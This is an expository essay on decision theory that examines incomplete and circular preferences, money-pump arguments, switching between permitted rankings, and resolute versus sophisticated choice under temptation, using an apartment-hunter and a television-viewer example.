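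Another argument for their conclusion starts with the two boxes before the agency adds the dollar. They offer exactly the same chances of the same apartments, so it seems she should be indifferent between them. Adding the dollar improves the left box whichever way the coin landed, so if her preferences are transitive, she should now prefer that box. Someone who thinks she may take either box must deny that gambles with the same chances of the same outcomes are equally good.

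If she lacks a preference because her desires permit several complete rankings, the state-by-state reasoning has a further weakness. To defend taking the right box, she needs a ranking that puts C above A plus a dollar if the coin landed heads, and one that puts A above C plus a dollar if it landed tails. No permitted ranking does both, just as no single ranking supported taking B over both A and C. If her preferences are incomplete for some other reason and no complete ranking fits her desires, this reply isn't available, and she would have to rely on the argument from equal chances.

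### The dominance argument against incomplete preferences

A related argument uses gambles to show that such gaps should not exist in the first place. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, in *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, rely mainly on two principles:

- Negative Dominance: one lottery is better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second.
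- Ex ante Pareto: if one lottery gives some people better prospects than another does, and gives everyone else equally good prospects, it is the better lottery. A prospect counts as better here if it is stochastically dominant, like the left box.

An example with two tenants shows how the principles can conflict. Ann and Ben each need an apartment, and the agency has two like A and two like C. Neither type is better than the other for either tenant, and adding a dollar to one type would not make it better. The agency can give them the same type or different types, and in both cases a coin toss decides who gets which type. If they get the same type, Ann also receives a dollar.

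| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Same type | Ann: A and $1; Ben: A | Ann: C and $1; Ben: C |
| Different types | Ann: A; Ben: C | Ann: C; Ben: A |

Under both plans, each tenant has an even chance of either type. Ann also gets a dollar under the first plan, so by ex ante Pareto the first plan is better. But every outcome of the first plan differs from every outcome of the second in the type of apartment one of the tenants gets. If that difference prevents either outcome from being better, no outcome of the first plan is better than any outcome of the second. Negative Dominance then implies that the first plan is not better. The conflict disappears if one type of apartment must be better than the other or exactly as good. *Share the Sugar* (2024), an earlier version of the argument, presents it as an impossibility result about incomparable values.

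Someone who believes in incomparable values could reject ex ante Pareto, perhaps because it ignores how the tenants' outcomes are linked. But a similar conflict arises for one person. In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, Lederman (2024) asks whether a puzzle about agents who care about several dimensions shows that rational preferences must be complete. The apartment hunter's choice in the other town can illustrate the puzzle. The totals there are 2c for A, 1 for B and 2 − 2c for C, where c is the weight of the commute. Suppose c can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, and a lower rent raises B's total to 1.05.

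A coin toss between A and C has an expected utility of 1 whatever c is, so every permitted function ranks B at the lower rent above the toss. But some permitted functions rank A above this cheaper B and others rank it below, and the same is true of C. If she prefers one option to another exactly when every permitted function ranks it higher, she prefers the cheaper B to the toss but not to either apartment the toss could give her, which violates Negative Dominance.

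In a related paper, Lederman proves more generally that if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes, Negative Dominance is incompatible with Independence, the condition on mixing lotteries that Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok used in their multi-utility theorem. He develops a consistent theory that keeps Negative Dominance and gives up Independence, so the argument does not rule out incomplete preferences. The drawback is that she could not prefer the cheaper B to the toss, although every permitted utility function ranks B higher.

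A different answer is available if an agent's desires permit several rankings. Under every permitted function, the cheaper B ranks above at least one of A and C, because the totals of A and C average 1, but which one depends on the function. Negative Dominance therefore holds within each permitted ranking and fails only for the comparisons that all the rankings share. An agent who adopts one complete ranking, and ranks gambles by a utility function that fits it, never violates the principle. So even if the dominance argument shows that her preferences should be complete, it doesn't show that her desires permit only one way of completing them.

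## Switching between permitted rankings over a series of choices

If the apartment hunter's desires permit several rankings, she can adopt one today and another next week without misrepresenting what she wants either time. But her choices may together leave her worse off, because she may pay to undo an earlier one. Philosophers usually discuss such losses in connection with money pumps, which they devised as an argument against circular preferences.

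### How the pump works

Suppose she holds the lease on A and has the circular preferences described earlier. The rental agency offers her B in exchange for A, then C for B, then A for C plus $25. She accepts each offer because she prefers what it gives her, so she ends up with A again but has $25 less, and the agency can repeat the offers.

She can avoid the fee by looking ahead, if she knows about all three offers and knows that a refusal ends the series. Reasoning backwards, she sees that she would accept the third offer. She would therefore refuse the second, because accepting it would lead to A with the fee, and she prefers B to that. This makes her first choice one between A and B, so she moves to B and stays there.

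Rabinowicz showed in 2000 that foresight doesn't help against a persistent agency. Suppose the agency makes exactly three offers and repeats any offer she refuses. She will accept the last offer, whatever it is, because it gives her something she prefers to what she has. Reasoning backwards, she sees that accepting the first offer leads to A with the fee and refusing it leads to C. She prefers A with the fee to C, so she accepts all three offers.

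This reasoning assumes that she would still choose rationally, and trust herself to do so, after making an irrational choice. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, find that implausible. They point out that the problem doesn't arise if the choices that backward reasoning recommends also end the series. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives an example, the Upfront Money Pump. In a version with the apartments, she again starts with A, and accepting any offer ends the series. The agency first offers to let her keep A for $25. If she declines, it offers her C, and if she declines that, it offers her B. If she declines all three, she keeps A for free.

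At the last offer she would take B over A, so declining C would get her B. She prefers C to B, so she would accept C. Declining the first offer would therefore get her C, but she prefers having A and paying the fee. So she pays $25 at the first offer for an apartment she already has.

### Losses without circular preferences

Gustafsson keeps the agent's preferences constant during each series. Thoma shows that someone whose preferences are never circular can suffer the same loss if she changes her ranking during the series. Suppose the apartment hunter's desires do not restrict her weights, and the $25 fee again counts for 0.05.

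| Weights for size, view and commute | A | A with the fee | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two offers: 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Third offer: 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.25 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

At the first two offers her ranking is C ≻ B ≻ A, so she trades A for B and B for C. By the third offer her ranking is A ≻ C ≻ B, and she pays $25 to go back to A. Both rankings are transitive and fit her desires. Someone who saw only her three choices could not distinguish her from a person with circular preferences.

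She can lose money from a smaller change. Suppose the weight of size can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4. When size weighs 0.4, C's total exceeds A's by 0.2, and she would pay almost $100 to move from A to C. When it weighs 0.2, A's total exceeds C's by 0.4, and she would pay almost $200 to move back. One round trip could cost her nearly $300.

Thoma explains what is wrong with such a series by a principle labelled Q. According to Q, it is irrational to make a series of choices when two conditions hold:

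- The series ends in an outcome y, although another series would have led to x, an outcome "identical to y, except that it has more of something one desires".
- Some alternative series avoids this defect, and in it "each individual choice would have been supported by one's desires" about the outcomes still available at the time.

In the example, y is A with the fee and x is A without it. The apartment hunter could have kept A for free by refusing the first offer. Her desires support that refusal because they permit a ranking with A first, so she violates Q. The second condition makes Q weaker than a similar principle proposed by the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou. If her desires themselves had changed between offers, avoiding the loss might have required a choice that her desires at the time opposed. In that case, she would not be irrational under Q.

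Q does not cover every bad series. Suppose her commute matters most, so that her desires permit A ≻ C ≻ B, A ≻ B ≻ C and C ≻ A ≻ B. She trades A for C while she holds C ≻ A ≻ B, then trades C for B while she holds A ≻ B ≻ C. She has paid nothing, but she ends up with apartment B, which every permitted ranking places below A. Q doesn't apply, because B is not just A with less of something she wants.

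Thoma also proposes a broader and vaguer principle, R. Its first condition, which replaces Q's, is that the series ends in an outcome that the agent's desires make unacceptable throughout, given what she could have had. Thoma doesn't define "unacceptable" precisely. If an outcome is unacceptable whenever every permitted ranking puts the same available alternative above it, R covers the move to B.

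### A dilemma for money-pump arguments

Q explains why it is irrational to lose $25 in this way. A money-pump argument is also supposed to show that the apartment hunter should give up her circular preferences. Thoma objects that the argument is either unnecessary or inconclusive.

If only one ranking expresses her desires, her circular preferences are mistaken anyway, so the argument is unnecessary. Suppose instead that the circular preferences and A ≻ C ≻ B both express her desires. When the agency offers B for A, she may refuse, because her desires permit a ranking that puts A above B. She avoids the loss and keeps her circular preferences.

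Gustafsson would not accept this reply, because he assumes that, at each point, only her preference between the options still available should guide her choice. On the desire-based view, that is false whenever her desires don't determine how two options compare, since she may then choose either. So whether the money-pump argument succeeds depends on whether rational choice must serve preferences or desires, which the mathematics of the pump doesn't settle.

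If a preference is a disposition to choose, she can't keep preferring B to A while refusing to trade A for B. But she can change that one disposition for the occasion and keep most of the others. Thoma compares this strategy with adopting a stable transitive ranking. A stable ranking is safer for someone who forgets earlier offers or doesn't know what the agency will offer next. Thoma sets this advantage aside because the argument concerns an agent who is certain about everything relevant, including her future choices. Thoma also points out that a stable ranking restricts the agent's choices even when she is in no danger of a loss.

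The advantage matters more for real people, who forget things. Money pumps give them a practical reason to settle on a ranking, especially if they trade often. But that reason depends on their memory and circumstances, so it doesn't make circular preferences irrational in general.

### When every step is permitted

Q is open to dispute because it applies to a whole series of choices. Thoma tests it with a case that John Broome described in 2001. God asks Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac. Abraham finds obedience to God and his son's life incommensurable. Suppose that either choice is therefore permissible. He sets out up the mountain to make the sacrifice, but reconsiders halfway. He has already damaged Isaac's trust, but both courses still seem permissible, so he turns back. This violates Q, because he could have spared Isaac without damaging that trust.

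Each of Abraham's choices was permissible given what he could still achieve, so it is hard to say when he was irrational. Brian Hedden defends time-slice rationality, the general view that the requirements of rationality concern only how an agent is at a single time. On this view, a bad series of choices does not by itself make anyone irrational. Levi similarly accepted arguments that rely on a loss within a single choice but rejected those that rely on a series of choices. *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments* (2006) challenges him on this point.

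Thoma offers several replies to the Abraham case. One is that some actions may be irrational only because of the series they belong to. Another is that Abraham may seem rational only because he loses just a little trust, and only once. He would seem much less rational if he kept going up and down the mountain, so Q could be limited to repeated losses. Sergio Tenenbaum's theory has a similar limit, since it allows an agent to waver at some loss to herself but not at a devastating one.

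The time-slice view can explain part of this difference without judging the series as a whole. Suppose the apartment hunter has already paid to move back and forth 40 times. She has good evidence that she will soon want to move again, so another fee will probably buy her only a few weeks in the other apartment. Paying it is a poor choice given her desires at that moment. She had no such evidence on her first round trip, so a time-slice theorist can say she was merely unlucky in how her choices combined. This verdict seems reasonable for Abraham too, but it is less convincing when the apartment hunter knows from the start that she will switch and pay, because she can then foresee the whole loss.

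Tenenbaum holds that a person can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. For example, someone who wants to write a book may always have something better to do for the next minute and never write it. Andreou doubts that such a person is rational at every moment, because someone who is frittering away her life is doing so now, even though no single wasted minute is enough to fritter it away. If Andreou is right, the dispute is partly about how to describe an action. When Abraham turns round on the path, he could be making a permissible choice and also be in the middle of wasting his son's trust.

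### Andreou's categories

In *Choosing Well* (2023), Andreou argues that people judge options by category, such as terrible, good or great, as well as by comparison. Unless something unexpected happens, an agent making a series of choices should not end up in a lower category than she could have reached. Andreou applies this rule to the whole series because a single step may never cross a definite boundary between categories, as with the self-torturer's dial. A person can therefore keep circular preferences, as long as she acts against one of them before her situation falls into a lower category.

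The categories are too coarse to reflect small losses. If the apartment hunter regards A as good both with and without the $25 fee, ending up with the fee doesn't put the outcome in a lower category. Andreou covers such cases with a separate principle, the stricter relative of Q. This principle forbids a series of choices if its outcome is worse than another available outcome in one respect and the same in all others.

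Thoma (2024), in *Preferences: What We Can and Can't Do with Them*, replies that the categories are unnecessary once rationality applies to whole series of choices. The rule mentioned earlier, which decision theorists call the Uncovered-Choice Rule, can replace them. It excludes an option if some rival is preferred both to that option and to everything that option beats. Applied to everything the apartment hunter could have reached, it allows A, B and C and excludes A with the fee. Gustafsson shows that the rule doesn't help an agent who applies it only to the options still open. By the third offer, the apartment hunter can no longer keep A for free, and she prefers A with the fee to C.

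The rule fails if she switches rankings, even when it covers the whole series. At the third offer in the table, her ranking is A ≻ C ≻ B, with A-with-the-fee between A and C. The rule permits only A without the fee, which she can no longer get, so it excludes both her remaining options and can't require her to stay in C. Q can distinguish the two options, because A with the fee is just like an apartment she could have had except that she has less money, while C is not. This explanation refers to her desire for money as well as her preferences between whole outcomes. Switching therefore gives a further reason to take desires as the standard.

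Thoma also doubts that categories could be the ultimate standard for choice, for the same reason that preferences can't be. People form both kinds of judgement from features such as the view, and can get both wrong. Someone might put A with the fee in a higher category than A without it. She should still avoid the fee, because what she wants hasn't changed.

### Gustafsson's argument for completeness

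Gustafsson thinks money pumps make a compelling case for completeness, the requirement that rational preferences have no gaps, as well as for transitivity. In the simplest version, the apartment hunter has no preference between A and C, and none between C and A with the fee. She starts with A, trades it for C, and then trades C for A with the fee. Each trade is permissible because she has no preference between the two options, but together they cost her $25.

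This pump differs from the earlier ones because her preferences allow her to lose the money without requiring it. She could also keep A, or take C and stay there. Gustafsson therefore also appeals to a principle of precaution. Roughly, an agent should avoid reaching a later choice that could leave her worse off and can't leave her better off. Critics find this hard to accept when the later choice is entirely up to her, because if she knows she can take C and then refuse the second trade, she has no need to avoid being offered it.

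Another reply is that she can follow a policy of filling a gap however she likes, but never taking an option if she has already turned down one she prefers to it. So after giving up A for C, she refuses A with the fee. Supporters of completeness answer that she now behaves as if she ranked C at least as high as A. That is true within this series. But if the agency offers her a new choice between A and C next year, the policy doesn't require her to choose C again, so she still doesn't have a complete ranking of apartments.

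Complete preferences wouldn't protect her unless they were also stable. A person who always has a complete ranking, but switches from C ≻ A ≻ B to A ≻ C ≻ B between the offers, makes the same two trades and loses the same $25. Gustafsson rules this out by assuming that preferences stay constant. If her desires permit both rankings, the argument gives her no reason to complete her preferences unless she also has some reason to keep the same ranking.

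### What could keep her choices steady

An agent who switches between rankings can also use the policy of never choosing an option worse than one she has already turned down. "Worse" must then mean lower in every permitted ranking, so that the policy stays the same when her ranking changes. The policy stops her from paying to return to A. In the example where her commute matters most, it also stops her from moving from C to B for free, because she has already turned down A and every permitted ranking puts A above B. She may still go back and forth between A and C for free.

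As long as her desires stay the same, following the policy never requires her to act against them. If she has followed it so far, then for each option she turned down, at least one permitted ranking puts what she has now at least level with that option, and so above any worse version of it. But she has to remember what she has turned down, and two people with the same desires and the same current options may have to choose differently because of their pasts. The policy can also conflict sharply with her current ranking. When size weighs 0.2, A with the $25 fee beats C by 0.35, which is worth $175 to her, but she must still refuse it because she once had A for free. A time-slice theorist would say she is letting a past mistake decide a present choice.

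Making a plan is another way to keep choices steady. The philosopher Michael Bratman calls it "brute shuffling" when an agent drops one commitment for another that seems equal or incomparable. On his account, agents who plan are under some rational pressure to govern their own lives over time, which counts against shuffling. If the apartment hunter plans to live in C, she can turn down later offers without weighing her desires again, and her landlord and employer can rely on her staying. Making this plan is less demanding than adopting a permanent ranking, because she needn't settle how she would choose in every other situation.

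It is hard to explain why she should keep the plan when reconsidering is easy and her desires permit A just as much as C. One answer is that keeping plans usually serves her desires better, but sometimes it won't. If rationality requires her to keep her plans even then, it is no longer only a means of satisfying her desires. A plan also gives less guidance when the agency makes an offer she didn't anticipate.

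Thoma's own proposal relies on a desire for stability. Here preferences are dispositions to choose, and many people want theirs to stay the same over time and not to depend on which irrelevant options are available. Once such a person has settled on a ranking, switching would frustrate this desire. Thoma suggests that the adopted ranking may then become the only one that expresses all the person's desires. If so, she shouldn't pay to return to A, and the worry about Abraham would disappear for her, because her present desires already favour the course she has chosen.

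But a weak desire for stability would not have this effect if it were weighed along with her other desires. A with the fee can beat C by up to 0.35, depending on the weight of size. To put C ahead under every permitted weighting, her desire to stay settled must add more than 0.35 to C's total, which means it must be worth more than $175 to her. A weaker desire leaves both rankings permitted, just as a small cut in the rent did. Thoma's suggestion works for weaker desires only if stability has the separate role of deciding between rankings that her other desires leave open.

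Gustafsson would probably object to giving a person's past choices this role. He argues that it is irrational to treat paying for A differently depending on whether one could have kept it for free. Thoma would reply that instrumental rationality doesn't require people to want particular things, so it can't require them to want stability. An apartment hunter who enjoys changing her mind has no such reason to stick to one ranking, and she can avoid paying for her changes by following the policy about what she has turned down.

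## Temptation and which preference speaks for the agent

A person whose ranking changes can lose out even when nobody is offering her trades. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* gives an everyday example. Someone likes to stream a television series during her afternoon coffee break, and she can watch no episodes, one or two. If she watches none, her break is dull but she finishes her work. If she watches one, she has an interesting break and still finishes. If she watches two, she sees more of the series but doesn't finish. Her preferences change during the break and then change back:

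| Time | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Before the break | one ≻ none ≻ two |
| After the first episode | two ≻ one ≻ none |
| Afterwards | one ≻ none ≻ two |

Decision theorists usually understand temptation as a temporary shift in preferences like this one. Suppose the viewer always acts on her current ranking and knows that she does. After one episode she would prefer a second and watch it, so before the break she can see that starting the first will lead to two. She can't watch exactly one, so she is choosing between none and two. At that time she prefers none, and she leaves the television off.

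She prefers one episode to none before, during and after the break, yet she watches none. Decision theorists call this way of choosing sophisticated. At each point a sophisticated agent predicts her later choices and aims for the best outcome she can still reach, which is just maximization if she is certain about those choices.

In effect, the viewer gives up the first episode to protect herself from the second. There are other ways to protect oneself. Gold (2021), in *Guard against temptation*, considers someone who wants one biscuit with her coffee but knows she will then want another. She could bet a colleague that she will stop at one, or give away the rest of the packet, though she would need to do neither if she could simply stop.

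Stopping seems rational because she always prefers its result to the one she would otherwise get. But when the time comes, she prefers to go on, so stopping violates maximization. David Gauthier and Edward McClennen each argued that an agent in her position can rationally stop anyway.

### Gauthier's argument from the best way of deliberating

Gauthier's argument starts from David Hume's example of two farmers, A and B. A's crop ripens first. Both farmers would gain if B helped A now and A helped B later, but once A has received help, he does better by not returning it. B foresees this and doesn't help, so each harvests alone. They could avoid this result if A sincerely assured B that he would return the favour. But A can be sincere only if he expects to see a reason to keep his word when the time comes.

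In 1994 Gauthier concluded that an agent should adopt a way of deliberating that sometimes requires him to act against his preferences. Before acting on an assurance, the agent compares how well he will do if he keeps it with how well he would have done had he never given it. He may break it only if keeping it is worse. Gauthier's argument has two tiers. He judges ways of deliberating by how well they serve the agent's preferences, and he counts an action as rational if the best way of deliberating requires it.

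The viewer can apply the same procedure to a resolution to watch one episode. Without the resolution, she would have watched nothing. Even after the first episode she prefers one to none, so keeping the resolution is better than never having made it, and she should stop.

Thoma objects that the viewer's preferences change, unlike the farmers'. If preferences are the standard of rational choice, the standard for judging ways of deliberating changes with them. Before the break, Gauthier's procedure leads to the outcome the viewer ranks first. After one episode, she would favour a procedure that let her resolve to watch two and then do so, so Gauthier's procedure isn't the best one judged by her preferences at that point.

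In 1997 Gauthier proposed a different procedure, based on what he called "vanishing point" preferences. These are preferences about similar situations in the future, and a tempted person often keeps them. While tempted to keep watching today, the viewer may still want to watch only one episode tomorrow. Gauthier thought the best way of deliberating would follow these preferences every day. Thoma replies that the viewer's ranking while tempted favours a rule with an exception for today. A desire to treat similar cases alike would rule out the exception, but instrumental rationality doesn't require anyone to have that desire.

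A defender of Gauthier can answer that the viewer could never have used the procedure she favours when tempted. It would also have to guide her before the break, when she prefers watching no episodes to watching two, so she would not have started the first if she had expected it to lead to two. Among the procedures she would have been willing to follow from the beginning, stopping after one episode gives the best result, even by her tempted ranking.

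This gives her a good reason, before the break, to want to be someone who keeps resolutions. It is a weaker reason to keep this resolution after the first episode, because by then she can watch a second regardless of what she would have agreed to earlier. To disregard that option, she would have to give some authority to what she was willing to accept before the break. McClennen tries to explain why she should.

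### McClennen's argument from cooperation over time

McClennen calls an agent resolute if she adopts the plan she likes best at the outset and then carries it out. He recommends resoluteness when it leads to an outcome she always ranks at least as high as the result of sophisticated choice. For the viewer, sophisticated choice leads to watching no television. Watching one episode passes McClennen's test because she always prefers it to watching none, but watching two fails because she prefers none to two before and after the break.

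On this account, different stages of the viewer's life cooperate for mutual benefit, as two people might. *McClennen on Resolute Choice* adds that this coordination saves scarce resources that the agent values both when she plans and when she acts. The viewer, for example, doesn't have to bet against herself or sit through a dull break. But after the first episode she has already had this benefit. She could still benefit from stopping if it made her resolutions for future breaks more credible, but if she cares enough about that, she will already prefer to stop and won't be acting against her preferences.

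Thoma argues that the comparison with cooperation fails however we understand the stages. If they are separate agents, the one who has to stop after the first episode did not exist when the earlier one made the resolution. She is like a farmer who harvests half his field, takes a break, and comes back to find that his neighbour has done the rest in the hope of getting help in return. It might be kind of him to help, but unless he cares about kindness or custom, he has no instrumental reason to do it.

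Suppose instead that the stages are one agent who has changed her mind. If the neighbour no longer wants help, the farmer has no reason to force it on him. Similarly, the viewer has no reason to serve an earlier preference that she has given up. For McClennen's comparison to work, the stages must be united enough for the viewer to regard the resolution as hers, but separate enough that her present preferences don't override her past ones. Thoma doubts that they can be both.

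Gold has a good answer to this dilemma. Suppose two people each do better by not helping, whatever the other does, although both do better if both help than if neither does. Someone who asks "What should I do?" will not help, but if she asks "What should we do?" she can see that both should help, and then do her part. Gold suggests that a person can reason in the same way about herself as a team over time. The viewer can ask what she should do now, or what she should do as someone who lives through the whole afternoon, and then play her part in that plan.

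If she reasons as a member of this team, she doesn't need an agreement with her earlier stage, so it doesn't matter that she took no part in making one. Her present preferences also don't automatically override her earlier ones, because they concern only what is best from her present point of view. Gold distinguishes team reasoning from merely caring about other stages. Someone who gives every stage's interests equal weight may still rationally give in, depending on how much each stage gains or loses.

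Gold's account explains how the viewer can act rationally at the moment she resists. But Gold accepts that giving in can be just as instrumentally rational if the viewer identifies with her present stage. Gold thinks we need a non-instrumental reason to show that she ought to resist, which concedes much of what Thoma claims. It is also unclear what the viewer prefers as a person over time. Her stages disagree about whether one episode is better than two, so an overall verdict requires weights for the stages, and those may be as hard to determine as the weights of size, view and commute.

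### Three explanations of the tempted preference

Gauthier and McClennen tried to justify resisting while taking preferences as the standard. If desires are the standard instead, we have to ask how the viewer's changing preferences relate to them. Thoma describes three possibilities:

- Her underlying desires shift during the break.
- Her underlying desires stay the same and favour one episode throughout. Her tempted preference misstates them.
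- Her underlying desires permit both the early and the tempted ranking throughout.

Suppose her desires shift after the first episode and now favour watching another. Stopping at that point doesn't serve her current desires. She may expect to have her earlier desires again within the hour, but instrumental rationality doesn't require her to serve them now unless she cares about doing so. The two-tier and cooperation arguments fail for the same reasons as before. She can still protect her work by taking precautions before her desires change, such as asking a colleague to interrupt her.

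If her tempted preference doesn't match her desires, she should stop because stopping serves what she wants. How she manages to stop doesn't matter. Maximization gives her no reason to continue, because she would be acting on a mistaken preference. Gauthier's and McClennen's arguments are then unnecessary.

The remaining problem is how she can bring herself to stop. *The Willpower Paradox* asks how a person whose strongest desire is to eat chocolate can also desire to use self-control to prevent herself. If preferences are fallible judgements, part of the answer may be that she can prefer the chocolate while suspecting that this preference is mistaken. That suspicion would give her a reason to control herself, but it wouldn't guarantee success.

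These are the only two possibilities if uniqueness is true. If it is false, her desires may permit both rankings, and a two-tier argument can then give her a reason to resist.

### When her desires permit both rankings

The numbers in this example are only an illustration. Suppose entertainment has weight e and work has weight 1 − e.

| | Work | Entertainment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No episode | 1 | 0 | 1 − e |
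| One episode | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two episodes | 0 | 2 | 2e |

Watching one episode beats watching none by e, so it ranks higher whenever entertainment has any positive weight. Watching none beats watching two when 1 − e is greater than 2e, which means e is below 1/3. Watching two beats watching one when e is above 1/2. The viewer's early ranking therefore holds when e is below 1/3, and her tempted ranking holds when e is above 1/2. Between those values, watching one episode ranks first and watching none ranks last.

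Suppose that throughout the afternoon her desires permit any weight from 0.2 to 0.6. She adopts a weight of 0.25 before the break and 0.6 after the first episode.

| Weight of entertainment | None | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 1.2 |

If she foresees the change and maximizes at each point, she watches nothing, which every permitted ranking puts below watching one episode. Her choice also violates Thoma's principle Q, because with one episode she would get just as much work done and have more entertainment, and her desires would have supported each choice leading to that outcome. The policy of never taking an option worse than one she has already turned down doesn't help, since she accepts the loss with her first choice.

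She can avoid it with a policy of acting on the same ranking throughout. If she keeps to a weight of 0.25, she watches one episode and stops. Thoma's objection to Gauthier doesn't apply, because her desires have not changed. After the first episode they still permit a ranking that puts one episode first, so stopping serves them as well as continuing does. She can safely start watching if she can rely on herself to stop.

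This argument supports steadiness in general, not resisting temptation in particular. If she acted on a weight of 0.6 throughout, she would watch two episodes, which is also better than none by that weighting. The argument also doesn't show that she would be irrational to abandon her policy after the first episode, since she would end up with two episodes, which a permitted ranking puts first. But if she can predict that she will abandon it, she has the same reason as before to leave the television off. So the policy is most useful to someone who faces the same temptation often and knows how she tends to respond.

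She may be able to keep a steady ranking even if her desires shift a little. Suppose they permit weights from 0.2 to 0.45 before the break and from 0.3 to 0.6 after the first episode. Every weight from 0.3 to 0.45 is then acceptable at both times and ranks one episode first. If her desires instead permitted only weights above 0.5 after the first episode, no ranking would be acceptable at both times, and a steady policy would require her to act against what she wanted.

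Paul (2015), in *The courage of conviction*, gives a reason to think that both rankings may be acceptable more often than Thoma suggests. Paul observes that many incompatible things seem worth doing, so even someone determined to do what is best must commit to some and leave others. Paul is discussing reasons, not desires, but if someone desires several such things, her desires may also leave her some choice about how to rank them.

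### Holton on leaving a question closed

After the first episode, the viewer may not be able to tell whether her desires have shifted or her preference fails to reflect them. On Richard Holton's account of willpower, she might be able to resist without deciding which. In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), Holton argues that temptation often corrupts a person's judgement about what is best, so she can't rely on that judgement to resist. Bruxvoort explains in *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) that Holton treats a resolution as a pair of intentions. The viewer intends to stop after one episode and also intends not to let anything deflect her from that intention.

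Holton thinks she can rationally stand firm if doing so reflects tendencies that are reasonable for her to have. If she doesn't reconsider, she never concludes that a second episode would be better, so she doesn't act against that conclusion.

Whether her tendency to stand firm is reasonable depends on the standard we use. If her underlying desires have shifted, the tendency keeps her from getting what she now wants, and Holton's account faces the same problem as Gauthier's. If her preference under temptation misrepresents her desires, the tendency protects her from a predictable mistake. If her desires fit both rankings, it gives her the steadiness she needs. So Holton's account is most convincing when resisting doesn't conflict with her underlying desires.

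Even then, it can be hard to leave the question closed. Gold notes that when the viewer remembers her resolution, she can easily infer that her judgement has probably shifted, since she made the resolution because she expected it to. Holton agrees that if she does reconsider, it would be rational for her to change her mind.

Bruxvoort discusses another objection, from Alida Liberman. The viewer's eagerness to see what happens next tempts her both to keep watching and to reconsider her resolution, so the second intention seems no safer than the first. Liberman replaces the second intention with a desire not to reconsider, supported by a person's wish to carry out her plans effectively. Bruxvoort answers that temptation can overwhelm this desire too. Being effective also doesn't require keeping every resolution, since a runner who follows her training plan too rigidly may injure herself.

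Bruxvoort concludes that the most rational way to resist temptation is to develop a character that isn't subject to it. This is sensible advice if temptation makes a person misjudge what she wants, because the change in her character would also make her preferences more accurate. The change is less obviously an improvement if her desires permit both rankings, since she would lose an attitude that had nothing wrong with it.

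### What could show which explanation is right

The viewer's choices don't distinguish the three possibilities, because each can produce the same rankings in the same order. Thoma suggests that the brevity of the change may be evidence that the viewer never stopped wanting to finish her work and was only confused for a while. This evidence is weak, since desires can also change quickly without any confusion, as when someone is hungry at noon and not at two o'clock.

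If she still wants to watch only one episode tomorrow, she probably hasn't changed her general view of how much work and entertainment matter. She may instead be giving extra weight to what she can have now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* lists such present-biased preferences as one source of poor series of choices. But present bias doesn't establish that her tempted preference is mistaken, because she may really want entertainment now more than she wants it tomorrow.

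When we judge whether a preference is distorted, it helps to have evidence that doesn't depend on which ranking we favour. Michael Bratman describes Ann, who plans to have one beer with dinner and then read a good book. After the first beer she prefers a second, although it will leave her unable to concentrate on the book. The alcohol gives us an independent reason to distrust her new preference. Gold uses biscuits instead of beer to avoid this complication.

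Even without alcohol, temptation may distort judgement. Bruxvoort points out that it makes some reasons more salient than others, so a tempted person struggles to weigh them objectively. If the viewer forgot about her unfinished work and changes her mind when somebody mentions it, her preference was probably mistaken. If she has all her reasons in mind and still prefers a second episode, a mistake is less plausible. If she later considers both rankings calmly and finds no reason to reject either, her desires probably permit both. An undetectable mistake remains possible, as with the self-torturer's two answers.

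In *Temptation and the Agent's Standpoint* (2014), Bratman argues that sticking with a resolution can be rational partly because the agent expects to regret giving in. If the viewer now cares how she will look back on her afternoon, this expectation bears on what she should do. Thoma accepts that most people care to some extent about how they will look back on their choices, but adds that this is rarely all they care about, so expected regret may not settle the matter.

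Regret is less useful as evidence of what she wanted at the time. Keinan and Kivetz's *Repenting Hyperopia* reports that regret about resisting temptation increases over time. Someone who turned down a second episode might therefore be pleased with herself that evening and sorry years later. Before using her regret as evidence, we would have to decide which of these later attitudes to trust, which is the same kind of problem we were trying to solve.

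Economists face this problem when they use people's "true" preferences to judge what makes them better off. DesRoches, in *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics*, notes that some philosophers think the challenges to such preferences are insurmountable. A further difficulty is that if a person's desires permit several rankings, no single ranking is her true one.

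### Lasting preferences and the request for an epidural

Thoma credits the philosopher Sarah Paul with the claim that a tempted person's more stable preferences have a better claim to "speak for the agent", even while she is tempted. In *The courage of conviction*, Paul describes a related view that an action is most fully a person's own when it expresses her values, her practical commitments, or her desires about which desires to have. Paul also says that temptation often, though perhaps not always, works like an illusion, making some options look more valuable than they are. On this account, the viewer's preference for one episode speaks for her because it reflects what she values when nothing distorts her judgment.

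Thoma notes an exception, using a case from Chrisoula Andreou. A well-informed woman resolves to give birth without an epidural, but during labour she asks for one. Suppose that for months beforehand she preferred to do without it, and that a week later she will again prefer to have done without it. Her preferences have the same pattern as the viewer's. If lasting preferences always speak for the agent, her request during labour does not speak for her. Thoma thinks that her preference during labour may more accurately express what she truly cares about, in which case instrumental rationality may require her to give in.

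Kannan, Jamison and Datta, in *Maternal Satisfaction and Pain Control in Women Electing Natural Childbirth*, observe that many women who choose natural childbirth ultimately request an epidural. This doesn't tell us which preference is the better guide, but it means that a theory of temptation should plausibly explain such changes of mind.

We have good reason to trust the woman's request. Even if she knew every relevant fact about labour beforehand, she may have underestimated how bad the pain would be for her. If she always wanted to avoid pain that severe, her resolution misstated her desires and her request corrects the mistake. The television viewer learns nothing comparable from her first episode.

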